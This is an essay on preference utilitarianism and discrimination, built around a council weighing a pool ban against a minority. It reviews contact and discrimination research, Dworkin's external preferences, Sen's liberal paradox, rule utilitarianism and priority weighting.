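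Researchers can't experiment on fully informed people, but they have tested whether meeting members of a group reduces prejudice against it. In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Lowe (2025) combined 41 experiments with a total of 39,623 participants. He included only experiments that researchers had registered in advance, and only the main outcomes named in the registration, so that researchers couldn't report just the results that came out well. Contact improved attitudes and behaviour by 0.08 standard deviations on average, which is like raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%.

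Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice* (2026) found a larger average effect of 0.29 standard deviations in 61 experiments on face-to-face contact, with more than 30,000 participants. There were signs that researchers had left weaker results unpublished, and the average fell to 0.15 in the experiments registered in advance.

Whether the ban at the pool wins could depend on which estimate is right. As a rough illustration, suppose contact would move some share of an evenly divided group from intolerant to tolerant answers, and would make the same share of the 900 supporters stop caring about the ban. Lowe's estimate implies a shift of 4%, so the ban would still win by 864 to 800. It would also win under Clochard's figure for registered experiments, which would leave about 832 supporters. Only the overall average of 0.29 would defeat the ban, by leaving about 770.

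People may also become friendlier towards those they meet without changing their minds about the rest of the group. In an experiment that Lowe describes, Salma Mousa randomly assigned Iraqi Christians to football teams that were all Christian or included Muslims. Six months after the intervention ended, players from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims, but she found no detectable effect on whether they visited a restaurant in Mosul or went to a mixed social event. Lowe found the same pattern in the experiments that measured both kinds of outcome, but Clochard found that contact also improved attitudes to the whole group. If Lowe is right, a resident could make friends with one of the 100 and still want the council to exclude the others.

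The kind of contact matters too. In Lowe's own experiment, Indian cricketers who shared a team with players from other castes behaved much better towards other castes afterwards. Playing against other castes seemed to have a negative effect, although the estimate was imprecise. Opening the pool to everyone would bring people into contact, but they wouldn't necessarily cooperate.

Someone who expects full information to remove prejudice could reply that these experiments gave people very little information. In half of Lowe's experiments, contact lasted an hour or less. Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2021), in *Prejudice Reduction*, reviewed 418 experiments on all kinds of methods and found that 76% tested only light-touch methods, whose long-term effects are unclear. But longer contact hasn't produced reliably larger changes. In Norway, researchers randomly assigned soldiers to shared rooms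 during an eight-week boot camp. Those who lived with soldiers from ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live.

These results give the council little reason to assume that informed residents would oppose the ban, though they don't show that prejudice would survive perfect information. Even if contact worked well, the mild dislike of 990 people would still outweigh a loss of 8 for each of the ten people they dislike, unless more than 900 of the 990 changed their minds.

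### What discrimination does to its victims

The council might also have underestimated what the 100 would lose. If it counted only the lost swimming, it left out the humiliation, the anger and the fear of being treated the same way in shops and schools. If these add 2 to each person's loss of 8, the total loss rises to 1,000 and the sum no longer favours discrimination.

There is good evidence that discrimination hurts people in these ways. *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer, Dorn and Mata, 2024) combined 73 studies that randomly assigned 12,097 people to face some form of discrimination or not. Those who faced it had mental health that was 0.30 standard deviations worse on average, with the largest effects on outcomes such as anger and hostility. The average was 0.25 when the experiment involved a single event and 0.55 when it led people to see discrimination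 as frequent or widespread. This suggests that a permanent ban would do more harm than one rude remark.

Most of the participants were young, educated women, and the experiments measured only immediate effects. Emmer and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because exposing people to severe discrimination in a laboratory would be unethical. Studies outside the laboratory cover longer periods but can't establish causes as clearly. *Understanding how discrimination can affect health* cites a review of more than 300 articles in which people who reported more racial discrimination tended to have worse mental health, with a correlation of −0.23. The association was weaker in studies that followed people over time and in those with representative samples.

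Research on same-sex marriage bans comes closer to the pool example, because voters in several American states chose this discrimination in elections in 2004 and 2005. The psychologist Mark Hatzenbuehler and his colleagues used national survey interviews with the same people in 2001–2002 and 2004–2005. Among gay, lesbian and bisexual people in states with bans, mood disorders rose by more than a third. Psychiatric News reports that among 442 gay, lesbian and bisexual people in states without bans, mood disorders became less common, while alcohol use disorder and generalized anxiety disorder increased slightly. According to WILL, an Illinois public broadcaster, heterosexuals in the states with bans had much smaller increases or none.

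These comparisons make it less likely that something affecting the whole country, or everyone in those states, caused the change. But the states that passed bans may have differed from the others in ways that particularly affected gay people, and the campaigns may have done as much harm as the laws.

The evidence gives the council a reason to consider more than the lost swimming, but it doesn't provide a number for the sum. A drop of 0.30 standard deviations in mental health isn't on the common scale, so somebody still has to judge how much people mind it compared with how much the 900 mind sharing the pool. If the figure of 8 already measured how strongly each of the 100, knowing what exclusion would be like, preferred to avoid it, adding the distress would count it twice. The council should also look for effects it has missed on the other side, such as the majority's anger at losing.

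Some discrimination causes no distress because the victims never find out about it. Suppose the council has no official ban but quietly throws away pool pass applications from the 100, who blame the post. Emmer and colleagues' findings wouldn't apply, since nobody would feel discriminated against. Hare would still count a loss, because he held that people harm him if they cheat him without his knowing. But the size of the loss would depend on how strongly each of the 100 wanted fair treatment and a swim. If that strength were less than 9 each, the total would favour throwing the applications away.

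## Leaving hostile preferences out of the count

The ban at the pool wins because the council counts the majority's dislike at full strength. Several philosophers and economists have suggested leaving such preferences out of the total. They give different reasons, and the reason determines which preferences they exclude.

### Harsanyi's list of bad motives

Harsanyi thought that our moral duties to other people rest on "general goodwill and human sympathy". Goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt someone else out of spite. So, in the chapter that Sen and Williams reprinted, he left preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the social total. A malicious person is still a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality doesn't count. The council would still count a supporter's wish for warmer water and ignore only his wish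 to hurt the people he wants kept out.

It is often hard to say which preferences belong on the list. A resident who mildly dislikes swimming with the 100 may not feel malice. Harsanyi mentioned in a note that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear formal criterion for either. He added that a satisfactory theory of the distinction would be a major step forward, but left it for another occasion.

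Sen and Williams looked for a criterion Harsanyi might have had in mind. He presumably didn't mean to exclude every preference whose satisfaction frustrates someone else, since two people competing for a job each have such a preference. He might have meant preferences that refer negatively to other people's preferences, but his own objection to envy also does this. They concluded that he was relying on a simple moral idea that no formal rule could capture.

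A list of bad motives also misses discrimination that comes from kinder motives. Suppose the 900 feel no sadism, envy, resentment or malice toward the 100, but are so fond of one another that they want every good job to go to one of their own. Applicants from the 100 still don't get those jobs.

### Sweatt and DeFunis

In a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books, Dworkin distinguished a person's preference for enjoying some good or opportunity himself from his preference about how goods and opportunities go to others. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* defines a personal preference as one about what I do or get, and an external preference as one about what other people do or get. Dworkin wanted utilitarians to count only personal preferences, whatever the motives behind either kind.

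He reached this view by comparing two applicants to law school. In 1945 the University of Texas refused to admit a black man named Sweatt, because state law reserved the school for whites. The Supreme Court held that this violated his constitutional right to equal protection of the laws. In 1970 a Jewish applicant named DeFunis applied to the University of Washington, which rejected him but conceded that it would have admitted a minority applicant with his record. DeFunis claimed the same right as Sweatt. The Court never ruled on his claim, because a lower court had ordered the school to admit him and he would graduate whatever the Court decided.

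Dworkin rejected the view, held by many lawyers, that anyone who condemned Texas had to condemn Washington too. He argued that neither man had a right to a place, but both had a right to "treatment as an equal", meaning that each school had to give their interests the same concern as everyone else's. This doesn't require equal shares. If a parent has one dose of medicine, one dying child and one who is merely uncomfortable, tossing a coin for the dose doesn't show equal concern. A school that selects by test scores puts less clever applicants at a disadvantage, and it can justify this if the community gains more than they lose. Washington could justify DeFunis's disadvantage in the same way, since more black lawyers might improve legal services for black people and reduce social tensions.

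But Texas could have made the same kind of argument. Its law firms would have lost business if they had hired black lawyers, and alumni would have given the school less money if it had admitted black students. Even an official without prejudice might have accepted both points.

Dworkin answered by examining the preferences behind the supposed gains. Preference utilitarianism seems fair because a person's chance of getting what she wants depends on how much she wants it and on what other people want for themselves, not on whether they admire her. But if clients leave a firm because they despise black people, counting their external preferences makes Sweatt's chances depend on what others think of him. The same reasoning excludes the lost ticket sales at the pool, where the customers were prejudiced even though the officials weren't.

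Washington could cite benefits that didn't depend on anyone's external preferences. It could also make what Dworkin called an ideal argument, that a more equal society is better even if its citizens prefer inequality. Ideal arguments don't rely on preferences, so a council that decides everything by adding up preferences can't use them.

### Does anybody count twice?

Dworkin also complained that external preferences lead to double counting. His example was a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose four residents want to swim, five want to see plays, and two don't swim but admire athletes and want the pool for the swimmers' sake. If every preference has a strength of 1, the theatre wins 5 to 4 when the council counts only personal preferences, but the pool wins 6 to 5 when it also counts the admirers' preferences. Dworkin said that the swimmers then benefit twice, from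 their own preferences and from the admirers'.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that this isn't double counting. Eleven people have one preference each, and the council counts each preference once. If it ignored the two admirers, they would get less than an equal say.

Dworkin answered that Hart was thinking of votes. Someone who uses her only vote to help the swimmers has none left for herself, but someone who reports an extra preference adds to her influence. Suppose the four swimmers are friends, and each cares half as much about each of the others' swimming as about her own. The pool is then worth 1 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.5 to each of them, so their total is 10, while the total for the five theatregoers, who don't know each other, is still 5.

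Hart seems right about the arithmetic. If each swimmer really wants the pool two and a half times as much as before, a theory that weights preferences by strength has counted her preference correctly. In Dworkin's example, people with devoted friends do get more than people without them, which is unattractive. But that is a complaint about fairness, and anyone who makes it needs to explain why friends' affection shouldn't add to a person's claim.

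Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives a more careful version of the double-counting argument by separating people's happiness from their preferences. In his example, person 1 cares only about his own happiness. Person 2 cares about her own happiness and half as much about person 1's, so her utility is her happiness plus half of his.

| Option | Person 1's happiness | Person 2's happiness | Total happiness | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility | Total utility |
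|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 7 | **9** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | **11** |

X has more total happiness, but Y has more total utility, because person 1's happiness counts one and a half times in the utility total, once through him and half again through person 2's concern for him, while hers counts only once. Ng thinks it is clear that society should choose X. Person 2 also prefers X, but her concern for person 1 reduces the strength of that preference from 5 to 3, and his preference for Y, at 4, outweighs it. If she had been selfish, her preference of 5 would have outweighed his, and X would have been chosen.

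This is hard on person 2, but whether anyone was counted twice depends on what the council meant to add up. Person 1 got more than his share if it was adding happiness, but if it was adding preferences, it compared his 4 with her 3 and counted each once, as Hart said. Ng concludes that happiness is what ultimately matters, and his table supports that conclusion better than it shows a mistake within preference utilitarianism.

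Hatred reverses the effect. If person 2 gave person 1's happiness a weight of minus one half, his happiness would count for half as much as hers. At the pool, admitting one of the 100 would benefit her by 8. If the majority's dislike is spread evenly over the people they want to exclude, each of the 900 residents would lose 0.01, or 9 altogether, so the council would count her admission as a net loss of 1.

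### Sarah's admirers and the Nazi

In "Do We Have a Right to Pornography?", Dworkin later gave an argument that relies less on counting. He imagined a woman, Sarah, whom many people love so much that they want her preferences to count twice. A constitution that doubled them outright would plainly be unfair. But if officials weigh everyone's preferences equally and include her admirers' wish, Sarah still gets much more than she otherwise would.

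Dworkin then considered a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, simply because of who they are. A preference utilitarian can easily be neutral between someone who wants poetry and someone who wants a parlour game. But she counts preferences because she thinks everyone matters equally, and the Nazi wants some people to matter more than others. Dworkin argued that she can't consistently hold that nobody's preferences deserve extra weight and also work to satisfy people who want to give some preferences extra weight.

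*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions whether this would be inconsistent. It points out that if the Nazi's preference won in a fair count, utilitarian grounds would justify its success, not his claim that his theory is true. The procedure would even have undermined that claim. This is a fair point about logic, since a utilitarian could carry out the Nazi's policy while thinking his reasons false. But the point does nothing for the people who would lose by the policy. If equal concern for them was the reason for counting preferences, she would need to explain how carrying out the policy shows that concern.

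The argument also covers fewer cases than Dworkin's first one, because it applies only to preferences about whose wants should matter. Most of the 900 may have no view about that and simply dislike the company.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended filtering more generally in his 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences". He distinguished filters on the inputs to a decision from filters on its outcomes, such as constitutional rights that forbid certain results. He argued that filtering inputs can be a way of respecting people, partly because they have preferences about their own preferences. A man who is ashamed of his prejudice, for example, may not want officials to act on it. Goodin also thought that people launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public, because disliking a group is a weak argument for a policy. But shame doesn't filter the preferences of people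 who feel none, and having to argue in public may only teach them to give more acceptable reasons for what they already want.

### Disapproving of something and being upset by it

Dworkin's filter removes some preferences that seem to deserve counting. It excludes a mother's preference that her child live, because that preference is about someone else. Ng objects that her grief if the child dies could be worse for her than starvation. He would therefore count the effect that what happens to other people has on a person's own happiness, but ignore any concern for others beyond that effect.

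Economists have told him that the second kind doesn't exist, because anyone who makes a sacrifice for another person must be happier for having made it. He replies with a story in which the Devil makes you press one of two buttons. Button A gives you slightly more happiness than button B, but sends everybody else to hell, while B sends them somewhere pleasant. You will forget the choice at once, so you won't feel guilty. Most people would press B, and their own happiness can't be the reason.

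This distinction handles hostility less well. It excludes a bigot's preference for keeping the 100 out if he is no less happy when they swim, but still counts his distress if the sight of them makes him feel sick. If sharing the water makes each of the 900 less happy by 1, Ng's rule favours the ban, just as the unfiltered sum did. Ng accepts that officials may have to disregard many such feelings because of practical difficulties and bad side effects, but protection for the 100 then depends on what the side effects turn out to be.

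The economist James Mirrlees gave reasons for ignoring some real distress too. In Sen and Williams's collection, he discussed Prude, who is miserable because Lewd is reading a book that Prude thinks obscene. Prude could easily pretend to be upset, so his complaint is poor evidence that he is. People also can and should discourage feelings like his. He could decide not to be unhappy about the book and still disapprove of it just as much, and Mirrlees saw no virtue in being miserable about other people's wrongdoing unless the misery spurs someone to prevent the wrongdoing.

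But Mirrlees added that if Prude can't help feeling sick, and nobody can keep him from knowing about the reading, it is better for Lewd not to read. At the pool, then, the answer would depend on whether the 900 could get over their dislike. Someone who had nursed his dislike until he could no longer control it would keep a claim that his neighbour, who could still get over the same feeling, would lose. This resembles the problem with Louis and his claret, except that here the burden falls on the people who are disliked.

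The filters treat some preferences and feelings quite differently:

| | Harsanyi's list of motives | Dworkin | Ng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice that doesn't affect one's own happiness | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Wanting jobs to go to one's own group, out of affection | Count | Ignore | Ignore, apart from any effect on one's happiness |
| A mother's grief for her child | Count | Ignore, as Ng reads him | Count |
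| Feeling sick at the sight of the minority | Ignore if it is malice | Ignore | Count |
| A sincere belief that theatres corrupt people | Count | Ignore | Ignore, apart from any effect on one's happiness |

According to Ng, Harsanyi moved closer to Dworkin in 1995 and suggested ignoring all external preferences, including kind ones.

### Kindness towards other people

Michael Winger, a lawyer who read Dworkin's essay, wrote that any welfare programme or charity must depend on external preferences. In his reply in The New York Review of Books, Dworkin said that external preferences aren't bad in themselves, and that nobody could be a liberal without some. But he thought a welfare programme should be justified by what it does for people's personal preferences, or by an ideal argument about fairness. Either justification would hold equally well in a country where most people opposed the programme.

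One clear advantage of ignoring kindness is that it protects people nobody cares about. Suppose two children need the same treatment and the hospital can treat only one. The first has a large family who desperately want her to have it, and the second is an orphan. If the hospital counts the family's wishes, the orphan has almost no chance. Dworkin's filter gives the two children equal claims. Under Ng's rule, the family's grief still counts, so the first child gets the treatment. Ng discusses a similar case, in which lots are drawn to decide which of two people must die and only one has close relatives. He says most people would hope that the person with relatives is spared.

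Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, argues that external preferences are too common for Dworkin's purposes. Dworkin wanted rights to block laws that were likely to pass because of external preferences, and said that minimum-wage laws were not among them. Regan thinks they obviously are, because they usually need support from people who wouldn't earn more themselves but think the result fairer. He believes the same is true of almost every law in a large and varied democracy. This makes it harder to identify suspect laws by asking why people voted for them. It is less of a problem for a council that adds up the preferences itself, since it can ask whether a minimum wage would win on personal preferences alone.

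### Wanting one's own kind of company

Some preferences are about oneself and other people at once. Dworkin's example was white students who want white classmates. Their preference is in a sense personal, since it concerns the company they will keep, but they often have it because they despise black people. DeBell (2006), in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education*, gives the harmless example of a football fan who wants other people to come to the game because she enjoys watching it in a big, enthusiastic crowd. DeBell thinks that whether we call her preference personal or external depends on which part of it we notice.

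The council can't tell harmless preferences from hostile ones just by looking at what people choose. A member of a small religion may want to pray only with fellow believers, and a white resident may want to swim only with other whites. Both are choosing people like themselves, so the council would have to know each person's reasons. Dworkin classed some black clients' preference for black lawyers as external, and he had to say that Washington's case was strong enough without it.

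Dworkin didn't think anyone could untangle such preferences in a society full of prejudice, so he proposed a rule about policies instead. Under this rule, no argument from preferences can justify putting a despised minority at a disadvantage unless the same disadvantage would have been justified without the prejudice. The rule doesn't apply when prejudice makes a policy's effects worse but is no part of the argument for it. For example, a government might let unemployment rise to bring down inflation, and employers might fire black workers first. Dworkin added that such a policy might be unjust for other reasons.

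The economist John Mori has worked out what it would take to separate the two kinds of preference formally. In the model of Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, each person has an outcome of her own, such as what she consumes, and her utility has two parts:

*u*(everyone's outcomes) = *u*self(her own outcome) + *u*others(everyone else's outcomes).

Mori then assumes individual sovereignty, meaning that if two options differ only in what happens to one person, society should rank them as that person does. He proves that if society also follows the expected-utility axioms, its utility must be a sum of the self-regarding parts, with positive weights, and must leave out the rest. The reasoning resembles that in the coin-toss example with the allotment and the garage. Nobody cares whether her own luck coincides with anyone else's, so society must be indifferent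 to this too, and its utility has to split into one part for each person. Sovereignty then requires each part to match the preferences of the person it concerns.

The theorem gives liberals a principled reason for Dworkin's filter. It would also help with Sen and Williams's objection to Harsanyi's filter, that a utility scale is based on all of a person's preferences and may stop making sense once the malicious ones are removed. If utility divides neatly into two parts, the council can subtract one and keep the other. But it won't divide if what a person wants for herself depends on who else is there. Mori notes that this may happen with schools, because pupils may choose a school for its other pupils. It happens at the pool too, so the theorem doesn't cover the preference that caused the problem. Developers who train AI systems on people's judgements face a version of the same problem because,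 as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, those judgements needn't match what people want for themselves.

Hostility can also affect the result through the weights. Mori suggests basing them on how much people care about one another. Society would set the relative weight of any two people at the geometric mean of the relative weights that everyone gives them. Suppose 900 residents care only a tenth as much about a member of the minority as about a member of the majority, and the 100 in the minority care about both equally. The minority's relative weight is then 0.1 to the power of 0.9, or about 0.13. If excluding the 100 would leave more room in the water, worth 0.2 to each of the 900, the majority would gain 180. With equal weights, the minority's loss of 800 far exceeds that gain. With Mori's weights, the loss shrinks to about 101, so the sum favors the ban even though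 no one's hostile preferences entered it directly. Mori's theorem also allows equal weights, so someone can accept it without adopting the weights he suggests.

### Hostility as a matter of principle

People who want others treated badly often say that morality requires it, and many of them believe it. Harsanyi's list hardly covers a man who wants the theatre closed because he thinks plays corrupt the audience, since he wishes the audience well. Dworkin's filter does exclude his preference, because the preference is about what other people may watch. Dworkin also applied the filter to a majority that wants the law to repress homosexuality. Critics had said that a utilitarian would have to give in to such a majority if its wishes were strong enough. He replied that if utilitarians count only personal preferences, their theory implies Mill's view that governments have no right to enforce popular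 morality.

A neutral-sounding policy can also reflect hostility. President Lowell of Harvard defended a quota on Jewish students by saying that if the university admitted too many, it would no longer produce the rounded men who were likely to lead the country. Dworkin agreed that Jews were then less likely to reach high office. But prejudice was the reason, and a utilitarian who accepted Lowell's argument would let that prejudice restrict their admission to Harvard as well.

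The filter also removes admirable convictions. A free woman's wish that nobody be a slave is an external preference, so the council would ignore it. But she believes slavery is wrong, and she might be surprised if officials added her dislike of it to the slaves' own wish to be free, as if it mattered how many people shared it. Dworkin thinks convictions belong in ideal arguments, where officials judge whether they are sound instead of counting the people who hold them.

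That requires officials who can tell good ideals from bad ones. DeBell points out that a white supremacist has an ideal argument too, and that Dworkin can reject it only on the ground that it denies black people equal concern and respect. A preference utilitarian can't reject it on that ground unless she accepts the principle independently of what people want. Sen and Williams saw the opposite risk. Most utilitarians think rival moral views are confused, so if they also discount preferences that rest on confusion, they will ignore every preference that comes from a morality other than their own.

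### Whether the theory still rests on preferences

Defenders of filters can say that our reason for counting preferences may also determine which ones to count. Goodwill can't justify counting malicious preferences, and the principle that people matter equally can't justify counting a preference that they shouldn't. Regan argues that if utilitarianism, correctly understood, already excludes external preferences, then rights that guard against them only help officials apply it properly. Dworkin may not have wanted this consequence, since he called rights "anti-utilitarian".

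Sen and Williams thought that a theory with such a filter had given up welfarism, because it treats someone's 5 differently depending on whether it comes from her own swimming or from keeping others out. The economist Peter Hammond, another contributor to their collection, was willing to revise people's utilities to take account of rights, but admitted that the revised utilities might bear little relation to their preferences. Sen and Williams asked how far anyone could take such revisions and still call the theory utilitarian.

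A filtered sum can even go against what everybody wants. Suppose Ana and Ben both smoke. Each has a preference of strength 1 to keep smoking and a preference of strength 2 that the other stop, so both prefer a smoking ban by 1. The council ignores what they want for each other, counts a loss of 1 for each, and rejects the ban. Mori accepts results like this and gives up the principle that society should follow unanimous preferences. Keeping the principle also has a drawback, since work he cites by Maya Eden and Paolo Piacquadio shows that, in a similar model, any rule that always favours an increase in someone's full utility depends almost entirely on what people want for others.

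The second answer seems more accurate, though it needn't worry everyone who uses a filter. Personal preferences still determine how much a swim or a law-school place matters to the person who wants it. But which preferences are counted depends on principles of goodwill and equal concern, and a preference utilitarian can't defend those principles by saying that people want them, since most people in the town with the pool don't.

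## Rights, general rules and extra weight for the worse off

The council can count every preference as it stands, including hostile ones, and still refuse to bar the 100 from the pool. It could give each resident a right to swim that no total of preferences can override. It could follow general rules instead of adding up preferences case by case. Or it could replace the sum with a formula that gives more weight to people who are badly off.

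### Two readers and one book

Even modest rights can conflict with what everybody prefers. Sen (1970) proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, and Prude and Lewd, whom Mirrlees used to discuss distress about other people's reading, also illustrate it. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it or nobody does. Prude thinks the book is indecent, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy even more the thought of Prude reading it.

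| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so society must rank "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". Respecting both rights therefore means that Lewd reads the book. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so if society also follows unanimous preferences, its ranking is circular.

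Sen's theorem generalises this by showing that no method of ranking options can work for every combination of preferences, always follow unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle) and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. The result matters to economists because they normally assume that any reasonable idea of social welfare will respect the Pareto principle, as Chang (2000) notes in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*.

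Measuring the strength of the two men's preferences doesn't help. If each man's first choice is worth 10 to him, his second 6 and his third 0, the totals are 16 for "Prude", 10 for "nobody" and 6 for "Lewd", so Prude has to read a book he would rather leave alone. Other numbers might produce a different winner, but "Prude" will always have a higher total than "Lewd" because both men prefer it. If "Lewd" also ranks above "nobody", as Lewd's right requires, then "Prude" must rank above "nobody" too, which violates Prude's right. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) contrasted this problem with the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, which can be avoided by comparing the strength of people's preferences. A person has a claim to decide what he reads because it is his own life, regardless of how much he or anyone else cares about it.

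### Contracts and meddling

The two men might be able to settle the matter themselves. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to. Both would prefer this to Lewd reading it, and neither would lose a right, since each would be choosing how to use his own. Both have to promise. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) points out that both men could read the book, so Prude will read it only if Lewd doesn't.

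But both men would be tempted to cheat. Prude could put the book on his shelf and pretend to have read it, and Lewd could borrow it once Prude had finished. To enforce the contract, somebody would have to make Prude read pages he hates and monitor what Lewd reads in private. Many people who believe in freedom of contract would still not want the state to do that.

Suppose the 100 have a right to swim at the pool but may sell it by contract, and that payments can move welfare from one person to another without waste. Each of the 900 gains 1 from the ban, so each could give up 0.9 to pay for it. That makes 810 altogether, or 8.1 for each of the 100, who would lose 8 by staying away. Everyone would come out 0.1 ahead. So a right that people can sell can still allow a ban that raises the total, but the majority has to compensate the minority for it. Anyone who found the offer insulting could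 turn it down.

Alternatively, the council could decline to follow a unanimous preference when it depends on people's wishes about each other's private lives. Sen thought the conflict might be a reason to give up the Pareto principle in such cases. The philosopher Allan Gibbard gives the example of two neighbours who hate each other so much that each would live in a house painted a colour she loathes if the other had to do the same. Left alone, they both choose colours they like, although both would prefer the two ugly houses. It is hard to believe that the council has failed them by leaving them alone. The case is less clear when people meddle out of kindness, like Ana and Ben, who would each put up with a smoking ban to make the other stop.

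The economists Hillinger and Lapham tried to narrow the rights, arguing that liberalism supports freedom of choice only where a choice doesn't affect anyone else's welfare. Sen (1971) replied, in a paper also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, that such a principle can't conflict with the Pareto principle because it never requires anything more than that principle does. It would defend a person's freedom "only so long as nobody else objects", so it wouldn't protect minorities. At the pool, 900 people object, so the 100 would have no right to swim.

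In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron (2019) offer a less drastic restriction, under which a person has the final say only if her choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities", or seriously bad effects, on others. If we take "strong" in its everyday sense, a mild dislike wouldn't remove the right to swim. But fierce hatred from ten people might, so the right would again depend on what hostile people feel.

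A deeper objection is that Sen has misdescribed liberty. *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (Sugden, 1985) lists several writers who think so, including Nozick. In Nozick's view, rights give each person control over certain decisions rather than ranking outcomes, and society chooses among whatever possibilities remain. Sen later accepted that liberty has this "process aspect", but he thought it also matters whether people get what they choose in their private lives. The conflict remains even on Nozick's view. If both men decide for themselves, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd didn't. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has shown that the conflict can also arise when people are allowed to conceive of the same events differently.

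Sen concluded that personal liberty and unanimous preference each limit the other, and that people's political values should help to decide which comes first. This is reasonable, but a preference utilitarian can't easily accept it. As Sen and Williams observe, if utility is the only thing of value, it must matter that both readers prefer a different outcome. A preference utilitarian can support a right only if having it satisfies people's preferences better than not having it.

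### Harsanyi's rule utilitarianism

Harsanyi thought that rights often do this. He distinguished act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its own effect on the total, from rule utilitarianism, which judges an action by whether it follows the best rule. The best rule is the one that would produce the highest total if everybody followed it in situations of the same kind.

Part of rule utilitarianism's advantage is coordination. Harsanyi imagined 1,000 people who strongly favour a measure and 800 who will certainly vote against it. Voting is a slight nuisance. An act utilitarian supporter will vote only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to do so, making her vote decisive. Since that is very unlikely, most supporters stay at home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians have to choose one policy for all 1,000, either "everybody votes" or "nobody votes", so they all vote and win.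 The example is a little unfair to act utilitarians, because even a small chance of deciding something very important could be worth the nuisance of voting.

Harsanyi put more weight on how rules affect people's expectations and incentives. An act utilitarian would break a promise whenever doing so raised total utility even slightly. Once people knew this, they would stop relying on promises and do fewer useful things in return for them.

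The same reasoning applies to property. Suppose the council lets out 100 allotments. Planting fruit trees means a loss of 6 for each tenant, but the grown trees will be worth 10 to her. By then there is an even chance that some other resident would value them at 12, and an act-utilitarian council would give that person the plot, raising the total by 2. A tenant who expects this has only an even chance of enjoying her trees, so they are worth 5 to her in advance. That is less than the 6 she would lose by planting, so she plants nothing. If tenants know that nobody can take their plots, they all plant, and the total rises by 4 per plot, or 400 altogether.

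This goes beyond Hare's argument for simple principles, which was that officials who calculate case by case will make mistakes. Even if the council judged every plot transfer perfectly, it could still end up without any trees, because the harm comes from what tenants expect it to do.

A secure right to use the pool could help the 100 in a similar way. They could buy season tickets, train as lifeguards or settle in the town without worrying that the next count will exclude them. The majority would also have less reason to stir up dislike of the 100 if it could never lead to a ban.

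Harsanyi gave rights some further support by recognising that people value choosing for themselves. If the best available plan has an outcome worth *W*\* and a freely chosen alternative has an outcome worth *W*\*\*, he would also permit the alternative when

*W*\*\* + *V* ≥ *W*\*,

where *V* is the value of having a free choice. He used this to explain why someone may read a novel for fun instead of spending every spare hour helping the poor. It could also count in favour of letting Lewd choose his own books. But *V* is a limited amount, so enough people who want to interfere could still outweigh it.

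### Could the best rule discriminate?

Harsanyi believed that the best rules would, with rare exceptions, protect rights even when violating them would immediately increase total utility. He also admitted that these rules might differ from traditional morality in some details, and discrimination could be one of them.

A rule might let towns bar a small minority when most residents want to. With 900 people against 100, the ban raises the total by only 100, so the rule does harm if insecurity makes each of the 100 worse off by more than 1, which seems very likely. With 990 people against ten, the ban raises the total by 910, so the rule does harm only if insecurity makes each of the ten worse off by more than 91. Harsanyi's impartial observer would also favour the second ban, unless insecurity did that much harm.

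Even if everybody belongs to some minority, a rule that names one group gives the others no reason to worry about being next. Harsanyi praised the early utilitarians for testing the customs of slave-holding and caste societies against social utility. Yet expectations in a caste society can be very secure, since everyone knows from birth what they may and may not do. The argument about expectations favours clear and lasting rules, which can be unequal.

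A further difficulty is that Harsanyi's rule utilitarians choose a rule for themselves but have to take the behaviour of people who aren't utilitarians as given. If 400 prejudiced customers will stop buying tickets unless the council bars the 100, rule-utilitarian officials must count the lost money as a consequence of admitting the 100, just as act utilitarians would.

Harsanyi could avoid many of these results by excluding malicious preferences before comparing rules, but then that exclusion, rather than the comparison of rules, would protect the minority.

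### Adding square roots, or looking only at the worst off

The council could instead change how it combines people's utilities. Under a priority rule, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. One such rule adds the square roots of people's utilities, so raising someone's utility from 2 to 3 adds about 0.32 to the total, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds about 0.15.

Suppose everyone in the town starts at 10. The ban moves each supporter to 11 and each excluded person to 2. With 900 supporters and 100 people excluded, the change is

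900 × (√11 − √10) − 100 × (√10 − √2) ≈ 139 − 175 = −36,

so the council rejects the ban. With 990 against ten, the gain is about 153 and the loss about 17, and the ban passes. Maximin, the rule that looks only at the worst-off person, rejects it both times because the lowest utility falls from 10 to 2.

Square roots aren't the only option. The table includes two formulas that favour the worse off more heavily, where *u* is a person's utility.

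| Rule | Supporters per excluded person needed for a ban | 900 against 100 | 990 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add *u* | More than 8 | Ban | Ban |
| Add √*u* | More than about 11.3 | No ban | Ban |
| Add −1/*u* | More than 44 | No ban | Ban |
| Add −1/*u*² | More than about 138 | No ban | No ban |
| Maximin | No number is enough | No ban | No ban |

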